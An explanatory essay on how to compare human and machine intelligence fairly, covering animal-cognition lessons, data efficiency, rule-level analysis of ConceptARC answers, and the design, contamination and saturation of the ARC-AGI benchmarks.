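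The method is laborious, as one of Bitterman's own examples suggests. Rats used to a favourite food work less hard for a plainer one than rats that never had anything better. Goldfish that had been getting 40 worms for striking a target kept striking it just as fast when they got only four. In *The Comparative Analysis of Learning*, Bitterman (1975) treats results like these as possible evidence that species learn differently, but warns that such differences are harder to establish than they look. The goldfish, for example, may have kept striking as fast because four worms were still plenty for them.

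In the 1980s the psychologist Euan Macphail took this doubt to its extreme. He argued that no one had yet shown any difference in intelligence, of kind or degree, among non-human vertebrates, because contextual variables could explain all the apparent differences. Most of his colleagues disliked the idea. Two called it "merely the epitaph on the head stone of comparative cognition", as Colombo, Scarf and Zentall (2021) recall in *The Comparative Psychology of Intelligence*.

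Some of Macphail's best support came from studies of pigeons. In a matching task, an animal sees a sample, such as a circle, and then has to pick the circle from two shapes. The experimenter then switches to new shapes or colours to test whether the animal has grasped the idea of "same" or has only memorised what to do with circles. Infant chimpanzees needed 816 trials to learn their first matching problem, but then did about as well with new objects from the start. Pigeons in early studies had to relearn nearly everything.

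Later experimenters made the pigeons peck the sample 20 times before the choices appeared, which forced them to attend to it. They also trained the birds with three shapes, which produce 12 possible arrangements of sample and choices. Two shapes produce only four, few enough to memorise. Colombo and Scarf report that, with both changes, the pigeons transferred what they had learned to new items as well as monkeys did.

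As Macphail acknowledged, there is no complete list of contextual variables, so a defender of his argument can always suggest another. *Macphail (1987) Revisited* is sympathetic to his hypothesis but accepts that it may be impossible to refute. Thomas, in *Overcoming contextual variables, negative results, and Macphail's null hypothesis*, objected that Macphail asked for consistent reports of a species failing a task, when such results are notoriously hard to publish. Bastos and Taylor (2020), in *Macphail’s Null Hypothesis of Vertebrate Intelligence*, argue from recent work on birds that species do differ in intelligence.

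Colombo and Scarf think the main difference between species is how much an experimenter has to adjust the conditions before an ability appears. Monkeys transferred what they had learned after touching the sample once and training with two items, while pigeons had to peck the sample 20 times and train with three items. Anyone testing a machine can likewise record how much help it needed along with its score.

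### Performance and competence

Cognitive scientists distinguish performance, which is what a creature does, from competence, which is the knowledge or capacity behind it. *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (Firestone, 2020) argued that people who compare humans with machines had mostly neglected this distinction. Babies drop their toys as if they didn't know that things fall, but they stare longer at a puppet show in which an object floats in mid-air. They apparently do know that things fall and just have poor control of their hands. In other cases, a fairer test confirms a difference in competence. Chimpanzees can't pronounce English, so researchers raised one, Nim Chimpsky, among people who taught him sign language. He learned some words and short phrases but never learned the grammar.

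Firestone's examples from machine vision show how much test conditions can matter. Tiny changes to a photograph, invisible to people, can make a neural network label a cat as a dog. People view the picture through an eye that blurs fine detail, so this difference doesn't prove that networks see nothing as we do. When researchers put a model of the retina in front of several networks, the changes needed to fool them also made the cat look more like a dog to people, at least at a glance.

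Experimenters can also give people a machine's limitations. Some networks confidently labelled a meaningless pattern of bars "crossword puzzle", but they were limited to a fixed list of labels that had no option like "some bars on a swirly background". When people had to choose from similar labels, their choices matched the networks' more often than chance would predict.

A fair test sometimes has to use different materials for people and machines. People can recognise an object from a small patch of a photograph until the patch shrinks past a certain size, when they suddenly fail. Networks tested on patches from experiments on people got worse gradually, and some researchers took this as a sign of a basic difference in how people and networks see. When the patches were chosen to suit networks, the networks also failed suddenly.

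One difference remained after this kind of scrutiny. Nine networks learned to judge whether one shape touched or enclosed another, but stayed close to chance when judging whether two shapes were the same. Some much newer systems still struggle with comparison. *ConceptARC at Scale* (Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues, 2026) reports that Qwen3.5-27B, an open-weight model, solved 83% of test grids in puzzles about the centre of something but only 36% in puzzles about same and different. Those puzzles also require the model to draw a whole new grid, so this may be a different weakness.

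Experimenters can also misjudge the human side of a comparison. Buckner (2021), in *Black Boxes or Unflattering Mirrors?*, warns against "anthropofabulation", his term for judging animals or machines against an inflated picture of human ability. In his examples from ape research, human children took a test on the lap of someone they knew, while chimpanzees faced strangers through a plastic screen. People who took the children's results as a pure measure of intelligence overlooked this difference in testing conditions.

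Buckner argues that critics of neural networks undercount when they say, as they often do, that people can learn from a single example. Human vision takes in about ten to twelve images a second, so a baby who plays with a new toy for ten minutes gets at least 6,000 views of it, and the brain replays some of them during sleep. He concludes that the ten minutes might count as tens of thousands of training examples. That estimate is probably too high, since 6,000 views of one toy contain much less variety than photographs of 6,000 toys. But a count of one is too low, even for an adult who can copy an unfamiliar letter after seeing it once, because that adult has usually been reading and writing for years.

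### The same instructions

In 2022, the cognitive scientist Andrew Lampinen described a case in which a fairer test reversed an earlier conclusion about people and language models. Earlier researchers had studied nested sentences such as "The keys that the man near the cabinets holds are rusty". Here "holds" must agree with "man", not the closer "cabinets", and "are" must agree with "keys". Language models did worse than chance on the hardest of these sentences, and people did better, so models seemed unable to handle nesting as people do.

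The people, however, had received instructions and training, while the models had received neither. Lampinen put a short prompt before the test sentences, with much less material than the people's training. A large language model then did better than the people had, and it also handled more deeply nested sentences than any that had been tested on people. When he reanalyzed the human results, he found that people may have been no better than chance at the difficult sentences when they first saw them.

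A few example sentences can hardly teach a model English grammar, so the model must have had most of the ability already. The prompt worked like the 20 pecks. A developer could abuse the freedom to choose a prompt by trying hundreds and reporting the best, while each human participant got only one set of instructions. It is fairest to fix the guidance for both sides beforehand and publish it.

### Chollet's conditions

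Equal instructions make two scores easier to compare, but the scores still measure skill rather than intelligence. Chollet sets three conditions for comparing intelligence. The person and the machine must be able to learn the same range of tasks, which he calls a shared scope. The evaluator must fix a level of skill that both can reach, and both should start with similar priors. His formula could in principle correct for unequal priors, but he considers measuring them fully impractical.

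If these conditions hold, the evaluator compares how much experience each side needs, on average, to reach the fixed level. The side that needs less is more intelligent. In Chollet's view, comparing the highest skill each side eventually reaches is not a comparison of intelligence.

Comparing how fast people and machines learn requires a fixed level of performance because they rarely stop learning at the same point. Suppose one typist reaches 40 words a minute after ten hours of practice and stops, while another reaches 90 after 200 hours. To tell which learned faster, we need to know when the second typist passed 40.

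AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, is a famous result that is far from meeting these conditions. By Buckner's figures, it learned from more than 160,000 recorded human games and then played over 100 million against versions of itself. Lee could not have played more than 50,000 in his life, so the program had at least 2,000 times as much practice. This is not quite the ratio Chollet wants, because AlphaGo probably passed Lee's level before its training ended, and we can't tell from the match when. AlphaGo also fails the first condition, because it could learn only Go, while Lee could also learn to cook or drive.

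### Video games and hours of practice

Researchers who train programs on video games usually report a human-normalised score. It places the program on a scale where random play is 0% and a human player's score is 100%:

(program's score − random score) ÷ (human score − random score) × 100%

Suppose random play earns 100 points, a person earns 1,100 and the program earns 2,600. The program's gain over random play is 2,500 points and the person's is 1,000, so the program scores 250%. This score is useful for averaging results across games that award points very differently. But it doesn't account for practice, so a program that earns 2,600 points scores 250% whether it played for two hours or two years.

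In 2015 DeepMind published results for DQN, a program that learned 49 Atari games from the picture on the screen. It practised each game for the equivalent of about 38 days. The professional tester who supplied the human scores practised for about two hours, so the program had more than 450 times as much practice. DQN reached at least 75% of the tester's score on 29 of the games. On Breakout, which mostly needs quick reactions, it scored over 1,300%. On Montezuma's Revenge, where the player must avoid several dangers and fetch a key before earning any points, it scored zero.

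Later researchers limited practice. The Atari 100k test allows a program 100,000 decisions in each game, each lasting four frames. At 60 frames a second, that is about an hour and 51 minutes of play. In 2021, EfficientZero averaged 194% across 26 games under this limit. A few very high scores pulled up the average, but its median was 109%, so it beat the human score on about half the games. These results are far more informative about learning than DQN's, because the program and the tester had similar amounts of practice.

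People and EfficientZero still had very different priors. In 2018 Rachit Dubey and colleagues redrew a simple game so that players could no longer recognise its ladders, keys and monsters. People then took more than 20 minutes to finish it, up from about two. An ordinary player, it seems, starts with a great deal of useful knowledge, such as the expectation that ladders are for climbing. EfficientZero had to discover such things from the screen. By Chollet's definition, starting with less knowledge counts in the program's favour. On the other hand, its developers had years of published results on the same games to guide their design.

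### Words heard and words read

The gap is even larger for language. Children hear or read fewer than 100 million words by about age 13. Meta trained Llama 3, a language model released in 2024, on about 15 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). That is roughly 11 trillion words, more than 100,000 times as many as a child encounters by that age.

A model may be able to learn grammar from far less text than large models are trained on. Since 2023, a competition called BabyLM has challenged researchers to train language models on no more than 100 million words. The first year's winners outscored models trained on trillions of words on the organisers' tests of grammar and understanding. These tests covered only part of what a large model can do, and BabyLM entries would be unsuitable for tasks such as giving legal advice. Still, the result suggests that much of the larger models' training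 text goes towards knowledge of the world and other skills.

The winning design made hundreds of passes over its text, which again raises Buckner's question about replays. A count of different words ignores repetition, while Chollet's measure of experience includes any repeats that a slow learner still needs. In the second year, the organisers found that entries trained with more computation generally scored higher, and for 2025 they limited models to ten passes.

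Words are also only part of what a child receives. A toddler who hears "cup" can usually see one and handle it. The second BabyLM competition let entrants train on pictures as well as text, but no entry in that category beat the organisers' baseline models. Pictures may help less than expected, but it is more likely that researchers have not yet found a good way to use them.

Puzzles allow a tighter comparison because the evaluator controls the number of examples. Mondorf and colleagues trained a small network from scratch on 1,600 new grid puzzles. It solved 17.6% of the test grids with three examples of each puzzle and 77.4% with 24. People typically see two to four examples of such puzzles and solve most of them, although the researchers did not test people on these particular puzzles. A report that gave only the 77.4% would omit that the network had many more examples than people typically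 see.

### Right answers and the rules behind them

A person and a machine with equal scores may have solved the puzzles in different ways. Beger, Yi and colleagues studied this using ConceptARC, a collection of puzzles in the style of Chollet's, each built around a simple idea such as "inside and outside". They gave o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 480 test grids, and asked for both the missing grid and the rule in words. They compared the models' rules with ones that people had written for an earlier study, and judged whether each rule used the intended idea, fitted the examples in some unintended way, or was wrong.

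When the grids came as text, with a digit for each colour, o3 got up to 77% right, slightly more than people's 73%. But in the condition where the team compared rules, about 27% of o3's correct answers came with an unintended or wrong rule, compared with about 7% of people's. The figure was also about 27% for Gemini and about 19% for Claude.

In one puzzle, the solver has to remove the top and bottom objects. Gemini proposed sorting the shapes by size, breaking ties by the number that stood for each colour, and removing the first two. This rule fitted all the examples but gave the wrong answer on the test grid. The numbers were only labels, so someone looking at coloured squares would be unlikely to think of the rule.

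The human figure is less certain than it looks because nobody collected rules from people who answered incorrectly, and about 19% of the rules for correct answers were missing or too vague to classify. People also worked from pictures, and might have found numerical shortcuts too if given digits. Beger and colleagues accept this, but point out that others had used scores on the digit version to claim that models reason as people do. Their team classified the rules reasonably consistently, with pairs of judges agreeing on about 85% of a sample.

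The human score depends on how many attempts count. *Comparing Humans, GPT-4, and GPT-4V On Abstraction and Reasoning Tasks* (2023) reports 91% for people on ConceptARC and 25% for GPT-4. The 73% human score counts only first attempts, while the original study allowed three. Whether o3 had overtaken people therefore depended partly on this choice.

With pictures, grid accuracy understated the models' reasoning instead. o3 produced the right grid for only 29% of the puzzles, but its rules captured the intended idea for 40%. Gemini produced the right grid for 5.8% and found the intended rule for 23.5%. The models often could not tell how many rows and columns a picture had. A developer who took the low grid scores as a measure of reasoning might work on improving reasoning when the model needed better visual perception.

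The team also tested a newer model, GPT-5.2, on puzzles in which they replaced the ten digits with symbols such as "?" and "&", which leaves every puzzle logically the same. On the public ARC-AGI-1 puzzles, its score fell from 77% to 63% in one run and from 81% to 67% in another. On ARC-AGI-2, it fell from about 23% to between 13% and 17%. The team suspects that training on such puzzles had fitted the model to the usual digits. The symbols may also be harder for it to read, but in either case the usual score overstates how well the model handles the same puzzles in an unfamiliar form.

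Another way to check whether a model understood the rule behind a right answer is to have it use that rule in other tasks. In *PotARCin*, Beger, Yi and Mitchell (2026) had models write a program for the rule, spot examples that broke it, invent a new example, repair a faulty one, and work backwards from an output to an input. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 both scored between 84% and 89% on the ordinary puzzles, but Gemini passed all five extra tests on about 58% of the puzzles and Claude on about 38%.

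Some drop in the pass rate is inevitable when a model has to pass all five tests. A model that passed each test 90% of the time, independently, would pass all five only 59% of the time. Contradictions between a model's stated rule and its answers are more informative. In some cases, a model wrote a correct program for a rule but then failed when classifying, inventing or working backwards. Its wrong answers agreed with its program only 21% of the time, so it had stated the rule correctly and then not followed it. However, these tests have no proper human baseline, and people also break rules they can state.

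Consistency is another useful check. The puzzles that Mondorf and colleagues generated have ten test grids each. Qwen3.5-27B solved 63% of the individual grids. It solved at least one grid for 93% of the puzzles, but all ten for only 23%. If its successes had been scattered at random, it would have solved all ten for only about 1% of the puzzles, so it seems to have had a working rule for some puzzles and a partial one for many others.

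The researchers also examined the model's internal activity, which tended to be similar for puzzles that required the same operation, such as recolouring or moving an object, even when the puzzles looked quite different. When two puzzles shared an operation and a third did not, the matching pair had more similar activity 73% of the time at the model's best layer, compared with 50% by chance. This is some evidence that the model forms its own general ideas, although they match the puzzle designers' concepts less closely. The researchers have not shown that the model uses these patterns to find its answers.

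### Abilities that people lack

All these corrections limit the comparison to things people can do. A signal based on a shared scope leaves out a machine's other abilities, such as finding a pattern across millions of protein sequences. Buckner describes a similar mistake in animal research. A psychologist who assumed that only animals that navigate by sight could have mental maps would never look for one in a bat, which may build its map from echoes. Fletcher and Khan credit Legg and Hutter's definition with not tying intelligence closely to human likeness, but they add that it leaves out the conditions in which an intelligent system would have to operate.

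The study of ConceptARC rules is open to the same objection, since an unintended rule that fits every example is not a mistake. Beger and colleagues agree, and they welcome nonhuman reasoning where it helps scientists find new patterns. But they argue that a system that works with people must also grasp the ideas people use, so that it can generalise as they expect and explain itself in terms they understand. This is a good reason to use a human-centred signal for building human-like AI, but a weaker reason to think that human ideas always generalise better, because a puzzle's designer decides which generalisation counts as right.

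The symbol swap avoids that difficulty. A solver that does worse when someone relabels the colours has a fault by any standard, so a developer can test for it without deciding how a machine ought to think. For abilities that people lack, developers need a reference other than human performance. Scientists who build programs that predict protein shapes, for example, compare the predictions with shapes measured in the laboratory.

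## Building tests that cannot be prepared for, and replacing them

Even when a person and a machine are given the same instructions and materials, a comparison between them can measure preparation if one of them has practised the tasks. Chollet therefore wanted a test that nobody could practise for, and the three ARC-AGI sets are successive attempts to build one. Developers found a way to prepare for the first two, and possibly for the third.

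### Core Knowledge

Every test assumes some knowledge. A crossword favours people who grew up speaking its language. Chollet's solution was to list everything his puzzles assume and to keep the list close to Core Knowledge, the basic understanding of the world that the developmental psychologist Elizabeth Spelke has studied in infants. According to Chollet and colleagues, people everywhere acquire it very early, typically before the age of four. The grid puzzles draw on four parts of it:

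- Objects: coloured cells that touch form one thing, which still exists when something else covers part of it and which can bump into other things.
- Agents: some things behave as if they had a goal, such as a line that turns corners to reach a target.
- Number: people can count, compare and sort small quantities, up to about ten.
- Geometry: shapes can be symmetrical, rotated, joined together, or inside one another.

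Chollet admitted that psychologists have not settled which knowledge is innate, so the list is partly a guess. It also covers only what a solver needs, so a language model can still use anything else it has read.

### ARC-AGI-1: one rule from a few examples

The 2019 set contained 1,000 puzzles on grids of up to 30 by 30 cells in ten colours, with about three examples each. In the first example of a simple puzzle modelled on one of them, the "before" grid contains three blue crosses, two red squares and a green bar, and the small "after" grid contains a single blue cross. The rule might be to copy the blue shape, to copy the cross, or to copy whatever appears most often. In the second example, there are four red squares, two green bars and one blue cross, and the answer is a red square, which eliminates the first two rules. The solver then counts the shapes in the test grid, decides how large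 the new grid should be, and draws the most common shape in it.

Chollet made most of the puzzles by hand. A program could have produced thousands more, but anyone who worked out how it made them could have solved all of its puzzles. Every puzzle had its own rule, so memorising answers would not help, and he kept 200 puzzles secret. He also assumed that nobody could easily produce new puzzles of the same kind to practise on. That was reasonable in 2019, when language models could not write useful programs.

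The secret puzzles were less secure than they looked, because each score revealed a little about them. *ARC-AGI-2* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2025) reports that the competitions from 2020 to 2024 all used the same 100 hidden puzzles, and that the organisers gave out an estimated 10,000 scores on them. Suppose a team adds a routine for mirror images and its score rises from 20% to 23%. The team can infer that about three of the hidden puzzles involve mirror images, and can try to gain more points by refining that routine. After thousands of such attempts, entrants may have tuned their programs to those 100 puzzles without ever seeing one.

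The test had other faults besides its vulnerability to brute-force search, which had solved 49% of the hidden puzzles by 2020. The public puzzles were easier than the hidden ones, so developers could not predict their score on one set from their score on the other. The most able people easily solved over 97% of the puzzles, so the test could not distinguish good solvers from outstanding ones.

### ARC-AGI-2: several rules at once

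Work on a replacement began in late 2021, and ARC Prize released it in March 2025. The format stayed the same, but the puzzles combine rules. In one of them, some coloured rectangles with holes in them act as a key to the colours of other shapes. The solver has to:

1. separate the rectangles that form the key from the shapes that need colouring;
2. notice that the number of holes links them, and that size and outline do not matter;
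3. count the holes in each shape, find the rectangle with the same number, and use its colour.

In one puzzle, if the red rectangle has two holes, every shape with two holes becomes red. The solver still needs to know only about objects, number and geometry, but has to work out what the symbols mean from the puzzle itself. In other puzzles, the rule depends on context. For example, the solver stacks shapes on the left or the right according to the colour of their outline. In others, the position of each piece depends on where the last one went.

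Longer chains of rules make blind search much harder. With a library of 100 grid operations, there are 10,000 times as many sequences of six operations as of four. The program that won in 2020 solved 17% of one hidden set of ARC-AGI-1 puzzles and only 1.6% of the matching ARC-AGI-2 set. Better-guided search solves more puzzles. *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* (Case and Danger) describes a program that uses no neural network and tries out candidate rules, guided by built-in detectors for Core Knowledge. It solved 13.33% of the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles at a cost of $0.000035 per puzzle.

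The designers also required that at least two people had solved each puzzle. They compared puzzles side by side and removed overlaps when they judged that one program would probably solve both. They matched the public and hidden sets for difficulty, so that people's average success rates on the two differed by no more than one percentage point.

At first, ARC-AGI-2 was too hard to be of much use. In May 2025, OpenAI's o3-mini and o3 scored 34.5% and 53.0% on ARC-AGI-1, but both scored 3.0% on ARC-AGI-2, where the organisers treat anything below 5% as noise. A developer who had made the gains that separate o3 from o3-mini would have seen no change in their ARC-AGI-2 score. Within about a year, the test had become too easy instead.

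### How to practise for a secret test

A learner driver who does not know the route of the driving test can still prepare by driving down every street in town. Something similar is possible with hidden puzzles. ARC Prize's paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes the procedure:

1. Have a model make up new puzzles in the style of the public ones.
2. Have it try to solve them.
3. Check the answers automatically and discard the wrong ones, which is easy with puzzles whose answers are exactly right or wrong.
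4. Train the model on the reasoning that led to correct answers, then start again with the improved model.

A laboratory can repeat this until it has millions of puzzles, and most hidden puzzles will then be similar to at least one the model has practised. This resembles Chollet's lookup table, except that the model stores ways of reasoning.

Keeping the test puzzles secret prevents a model from memorising their answers, but it protects much less against this kind of practice if the hidden puzzles are similar to the public ones. The designers of ARC-AGI-2 matched the two sets to correct a fault in ARC-AGI-1, which probably made the public puzzles a better guide to the hidden ones.

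The best-known evidence of such preparation comes from Gemini 3 Deep Think, a version of Google's model that reasons at length. ARC Prize gave it grids of digits without naming the test or mentioning colours, but the model wrote "Green (3)" and "Magenta (6)" in its reasoning, which match ARC's colour code. It had almost certainly seen a lot of ARC material in training.

The model could have learned the color code from the public puzzles, which had been on the internet for six years, so knowing the code does not show that anyone leaked the hidden puzzles or trained the model on generated ones. Knowing that 3 means green is also not enough to solve a puzzle. Chollet and colleagues believe that models have become fitted to the ARC format, but they cannot tell whether this was accidental or deliberate, or how much it raised the scores. GPT-5.2's score dropped when Beger and colleagues replaced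 the digits with symbols, which gives at most a rough idea of the size of the effect for that model.

Even a small model can score well on ARC-AGI-1 by practicing the format alone. Cognizant's *Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1* (2026) describes a network with 75 million parameters, trained from scratch on ARC puzzles and altered copies of them. It solved about 76% of the public ARC-AGI-1 evaluation puzzles, and training it and producing the answers took a little over four hours on one graphics card. The model had no general knowledge from the internet, so such knowledge cannot explain the score. It solved only about 17% of ARC-AGI-2, so combining rules in the puzzles did make this kind of practice less effective. These results don't settle whether the model is intelligent, though Chollet's formula would give it some credit for learning from so little data.

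### ARC-AGI-3: games without instructions

In 2019 Chollet called his format too limited because a solver could not try something, see what happened and try again. The games of ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, allow this. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in 16 colours. Depending on the game, the player can use up to five action keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nothing moves until the player acts, so quick reactions do not help. Each game has at least six levels, and in the later ones the player must combine what they learned earlier.

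A player of the game cd82 might begin by trying the keys. One turns a container and another pours paint. The direction the container faces determines which side of the picture gets painted. A small image in the top left corner is the target, although the game doesn't indicate this. To copy the image, the player has to work out which way to turn the container before each pour.

Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 failed at the last part. The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* reports that by its fourth step the model had identified one key that turned the container, and by its sixth another that poured paint, but it never found a way to combine them to copy the target.

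Other games require different discoveries. *Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?* (2026) describes ft09, in which small patterned tiles indicate which neighbouring tiles must match a reference colour and which must differ from it. Someone who had mastered the paint game would have little advantage in ft09.

The assumed knowledge now includes some basic physics, such as gravity and bouncing. The designers banned letters, numerals, pictures of real things such as keys or flowers, and conventions such as green for "go". They also tried to avoid any resemblance to existing games, but models still found some. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, for example, misidentified one game, ls20, as Breakout and identified its central object as possibly the ball. The games also use video game conventions, such as levels and the three lives in ls20, so a person who has never played video games may start at a slight disadvantage.

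### Checking the games

To prevent wins by luck, the designers had a program play at random. The first run lasted up to 50,000 moves and a longer one up to a million, during which no level after the first could be won. The designers also mapped the states a player could reach and required that a random player win a level no more than once in 10,000 attempts. They were more lenient with first levels, which serve as tutorials. In the game ls20, random play wins the first level once in 355 attempts.

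These checks rule out luck but not systematic search. The winning entry in a 2025 preview contest trained a small network to predict which actions would change the screen, and used the predictions to explore more efficiently than a random player. It scored 12.58% on three hidden games. When the full set came out, the leading language models scored below 1%, although on different games.

The designers also checked whether games were too similar. Two games probably were if one program could solve both and was at least 50% shorter than their separate solutions combined. For example, if each game's solution takes 400 lines, the pair fails the check if a single program of 400 lines or fewer can solve both.

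This standard is easy to pass. If the two solutions shared 300 of their 400 lines, the combined program would need 500 lines, only 37.5% less than 800, and both games would pass. A program that solves both games can't be shorter than the shortest program for either game alone. If the designers always had the shortest solutions, games could fail only if their solutions were equally long and practically the same. Real solutions are rarely the shortest possible, so the check can catch somewhat more, but it mainly removes near-duplicates.

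The most important change in ARC-AGI-3 was to make the private games different from the public ones. ARC-AGI-2 had about ten public puzzles for each private one, whereas ARC-AGI-3 has 25 public games and 110 private ones. Half of the private games are for testing models on their makers' servers, which carries a small risk of leaks, and the rest are for the competition. The private games are harder and have mostly different mechanics, so practising on the public ones should help less. However, developers can no longer use the public games to estimate how well a system will do on the test.

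### Did preparation still work?

ARC Prize tested this before the launch with harnesses, the software around a model that passes it observations, stores its notes and carries out its actions. The foundation hired researchers to build harnesses using three public games, ls20, ft09 and vc33, and then tried the harnesses on the other public games. With a harness from Duke University, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a version of the game TR87 and 0% on another game, BP35. Without the harness, it scored 0% on both.

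The foundation concludes that success with a specially built harness does not carry over to unseen games, and The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* describes TR87 as a known game and BP35 as an unfamiliar one. But TR87 is not among the three games that *ARC-AGI-3* lists as available to the builders. If that list is complete, the harness helped with one new game and not with another, which suggests uneven transfer rather than none. The 97.1% score does show that the model could read the screen and use the controls.

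Later harnesses worked on nearly all the public games. *Schema* (2026) reports that four combinations of model and settings scored 86.1% to 99.2% with its harness, compared with 1.2% to 20.2% with the basic official software. It concludes that leading models can understand unfamiliar environments if they have the right harness. A harness that works on 25 games is much better evidence of generality than one that works only on TR87.

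However, these games were public by then. *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (2026) also reports scores near the maximum, but warns that its newer models were released after the games and may have been trained on them. The researchers hid the games' names, but a model might still recognise a game from how it looks or behaves. Developers can also tune a harness to the public set without writing rules for any particular game. Most of the work on the agent in *Executable World Models for ARC-AGI-3 in the Era of Coding Agents* (2026) used the public game ls20, and the researchers say only the private games can directly test how well the agent generalises.

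ARC Prize never lists scores on the public games on its official leaderboard. To show why, it released a program that gets 100% on all of them by replaying human players' moves.

People outside ARC Prize can also check for preparation by testing models on a different set of games. In 2026 Claude Opus 5, which Anthropic developed after the ARC-AGI-3 format became public, scored 30.2% on that test. The previous record was 7.8%. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* compares this result with one on Witness, a private collection of puzzle games built by Guanghan Ning. Opus 5 scored 43.4 on Witness, about level with a rival model, Kimi K3, and with Anthropic's Fable 5. Its lead over its predecessor, Opus 4.8, was far smaller than on ARC-AGI-3. Opus 5 stated the hidden rules of a puzzle with familiar mechanics before making a move, but it did worse than Opus 4.8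 in a game that combined rules in a less usual way.

Ning thinks this pattern fits a model trained on material for this type of game. Greg Kamradt of ARC Prize replied that one bad game may be an isolated failure. He added that Opus 4.8 had also beaten Opus 5 on some ARC-AGI-3 games despite being far behind overall. Ning later clarified that Opus 5 had improved across Witness as a whole, but by much less.

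The difference in gains is suggestive, but the two tests award points differently. ARC-AGI-3 squares a measure of efficiency, so a model's score can rise steeply once it starts finishing levels without wasting moves. Results on Witness also can't show what Anthropic trained on. An evaluator would need detailed results from many more unfamiliar games to find out how much of the gain came from preparation.

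By September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 99.9% on private games in a setup that kept its reasoning from one move to the next. Practice on imitation games may have contributed, but the private games have mostly unfamiliar mechanics, so the model still had to work out a great deal during play. Faisal reports that an entry that can run offline won that year's ARC-AGI-3 competition with 72.56%, so leaks are also unlikely to explain the whole advance.

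### When a test is used up

*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (2026), a study of 60 tests for language models, defines saturation as the point at which a benchmark no longer reliably separates the best systems. The clearest sign is that the differences between the top systems are no larger than chance would produce. In mid-November 2026, for example, GPT-6.2 led Claude Fable 5.2 on ARC-AGI-2 by two percentage points, or two to three of the leaderboard's 120 puzzles. The margin of error for such a difference is about three percentage points, and statisticians usually double it, so a laboratory that chose between the two models on this basis would do little better than chance.

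Whether a test is saturated depends on its conditions as well as its tasks. The best models score close to the maximum on ARC-AGI-3 when they can keep their reasoning between moves. Under ARC Prize's standard conditions, which let them keep only their visible notes, three leading models scored 81.2%, 70.3% and 49.8% in December 2026, so the test still separates them well. A test that every model answers correctly can also be useful for comparing costs. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* reports that the cost of a high score on ARC-AGI-1 fell from $4,500 per puzzle to about $12 in a year.

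A saturated test is not necessarily a failure. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* points out that if the test was valid, saturation means AI can now do the task. Designers who make their tests easy for people should expect saturation at around the human level, because these tests have no harder tasks on which a better system could score higher.

It is hard to predict when a test will saturate. In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), the writer Benjamin Todd compared 18 months of AI forecasts with what happened. Todd had been more optimistic than most. He had predicted that models would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, but they reached 94% by September.

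Models have also been reaching high scores sooner on each new ARC test. They took about five years to reach 88% on ARC-AGI-1 and about 16 months to pass 90% on ARC-AGI-2. GPT-6 Astra achieved its score on ARC-AGI-3 after around six months. In July 2026, when the record on ARC-AGI-3 was still 7.8%, the commentator Alberto extended the trend in *OpenAI GPT-5.6* and concluded that the test would be saturated by the end of the year. That forecast was closer than most of its kind.

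Designers need to start on a replacement long before the current test stops being informative. ARC-AGI-2 took more than three years from first work to release, and a field that waited that long for its next test would have no useful measure of progress in the meantime. Evidence of contamination is a reason to replace a test even if scores are still low, because further gains will be hard to interpret.

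### Moving the goalposts

The AI effect is the habit of no longer counting an achievement as intelligence once a machine manages it. The computer scientist Larry Tesler used to say that intelligence is whatever machines haven't done yet. In 1979 the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter predicted that any program able to beat everyone at chess would have general intelligence. When Deep Blue began to challenge Kasparov in 1996, Hofstadter said he no longer believed chess required thought. He had moved the goalposts, but this was a sensible response to a program that could only play chess.

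ARC Prize is open to the same charge, since it has answered each success with a harder test. In April 2026, Semafor's *AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives* reported the foundation's claim that ARC-AGI-3 would signal AGI's arrival. Five months later a model reached the top of the scale, and ARC Prize said it was not claiming that AGI had arrived. Earlier, in 2019, Chollet had also suggested that a program with human-level scores on the first set could learn, from a few demonstrations, a wide range of tasks that normally require human intelligence. He called this highly speculative and compared it with Newell's hopes for chess.

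In the foundation's defence, it had said beforehand that a high score would not show that a system had reached AGI. A summary of a 2025 talk by Chollet, *ARC-AGI-2 overview with François Chollet* (2025), makes this point and explains that the tests measure progress towards AGI. ARC Prize says that it made the same point when it launched ARC-AGI-3. It describes its aim as measuring the remaining gap between AI and people, which changes as AI improves. It also still credits earlier successes, and treats o3's result on ARC-AGI-1 as the moment when AI began to reason about new problems.

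Replacing a test is reasonable if its designers say in advance what passing it would mean and stand by that interpretation afterwards. ARC Prize has mostly done this in its technical writing. The publicity was less careful, and anyone who read only that a test would warn of AGI has some reason to feel misled.

### Deciding in advance when to stop

An endless series of tests would make the charge impossible to answer, so Chollet proposed a stopping rule in December 2024. He said AGI will have arrived when it becomes impossible to create tasks that are easy for ordinary people but hard for AI. This rule has an advantage over any single test because developers cannot train for tasks that nobody has thought of yet.

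The rule is hard to apply because designers who can't find such a task may not have looked hard enough. One odd weakness, such as a visual illusion that confuses only machines, could also delay the verdict for decades even if AI did almost everything else better than people. An evaluator could make the rule more practical by setting limits on the search in advance, for example by giving several independent teams a year and a fixed budget, and by stating how many such tasks would count as a failure.

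Demis Hassabis, who co-founded DeepMind, has proposed a more definite criterion. As The Free Press Journal reported in *'It's Soon'* (October 2026), he would train a system only on what people knew in 1911 and see whether it could derive general relativity, the theory of gravity Einstein completed in 1915. The criterion can't be changed later, because the answer is already known, and a pass would be very strong evidence that a system can produce a new scientific idea.

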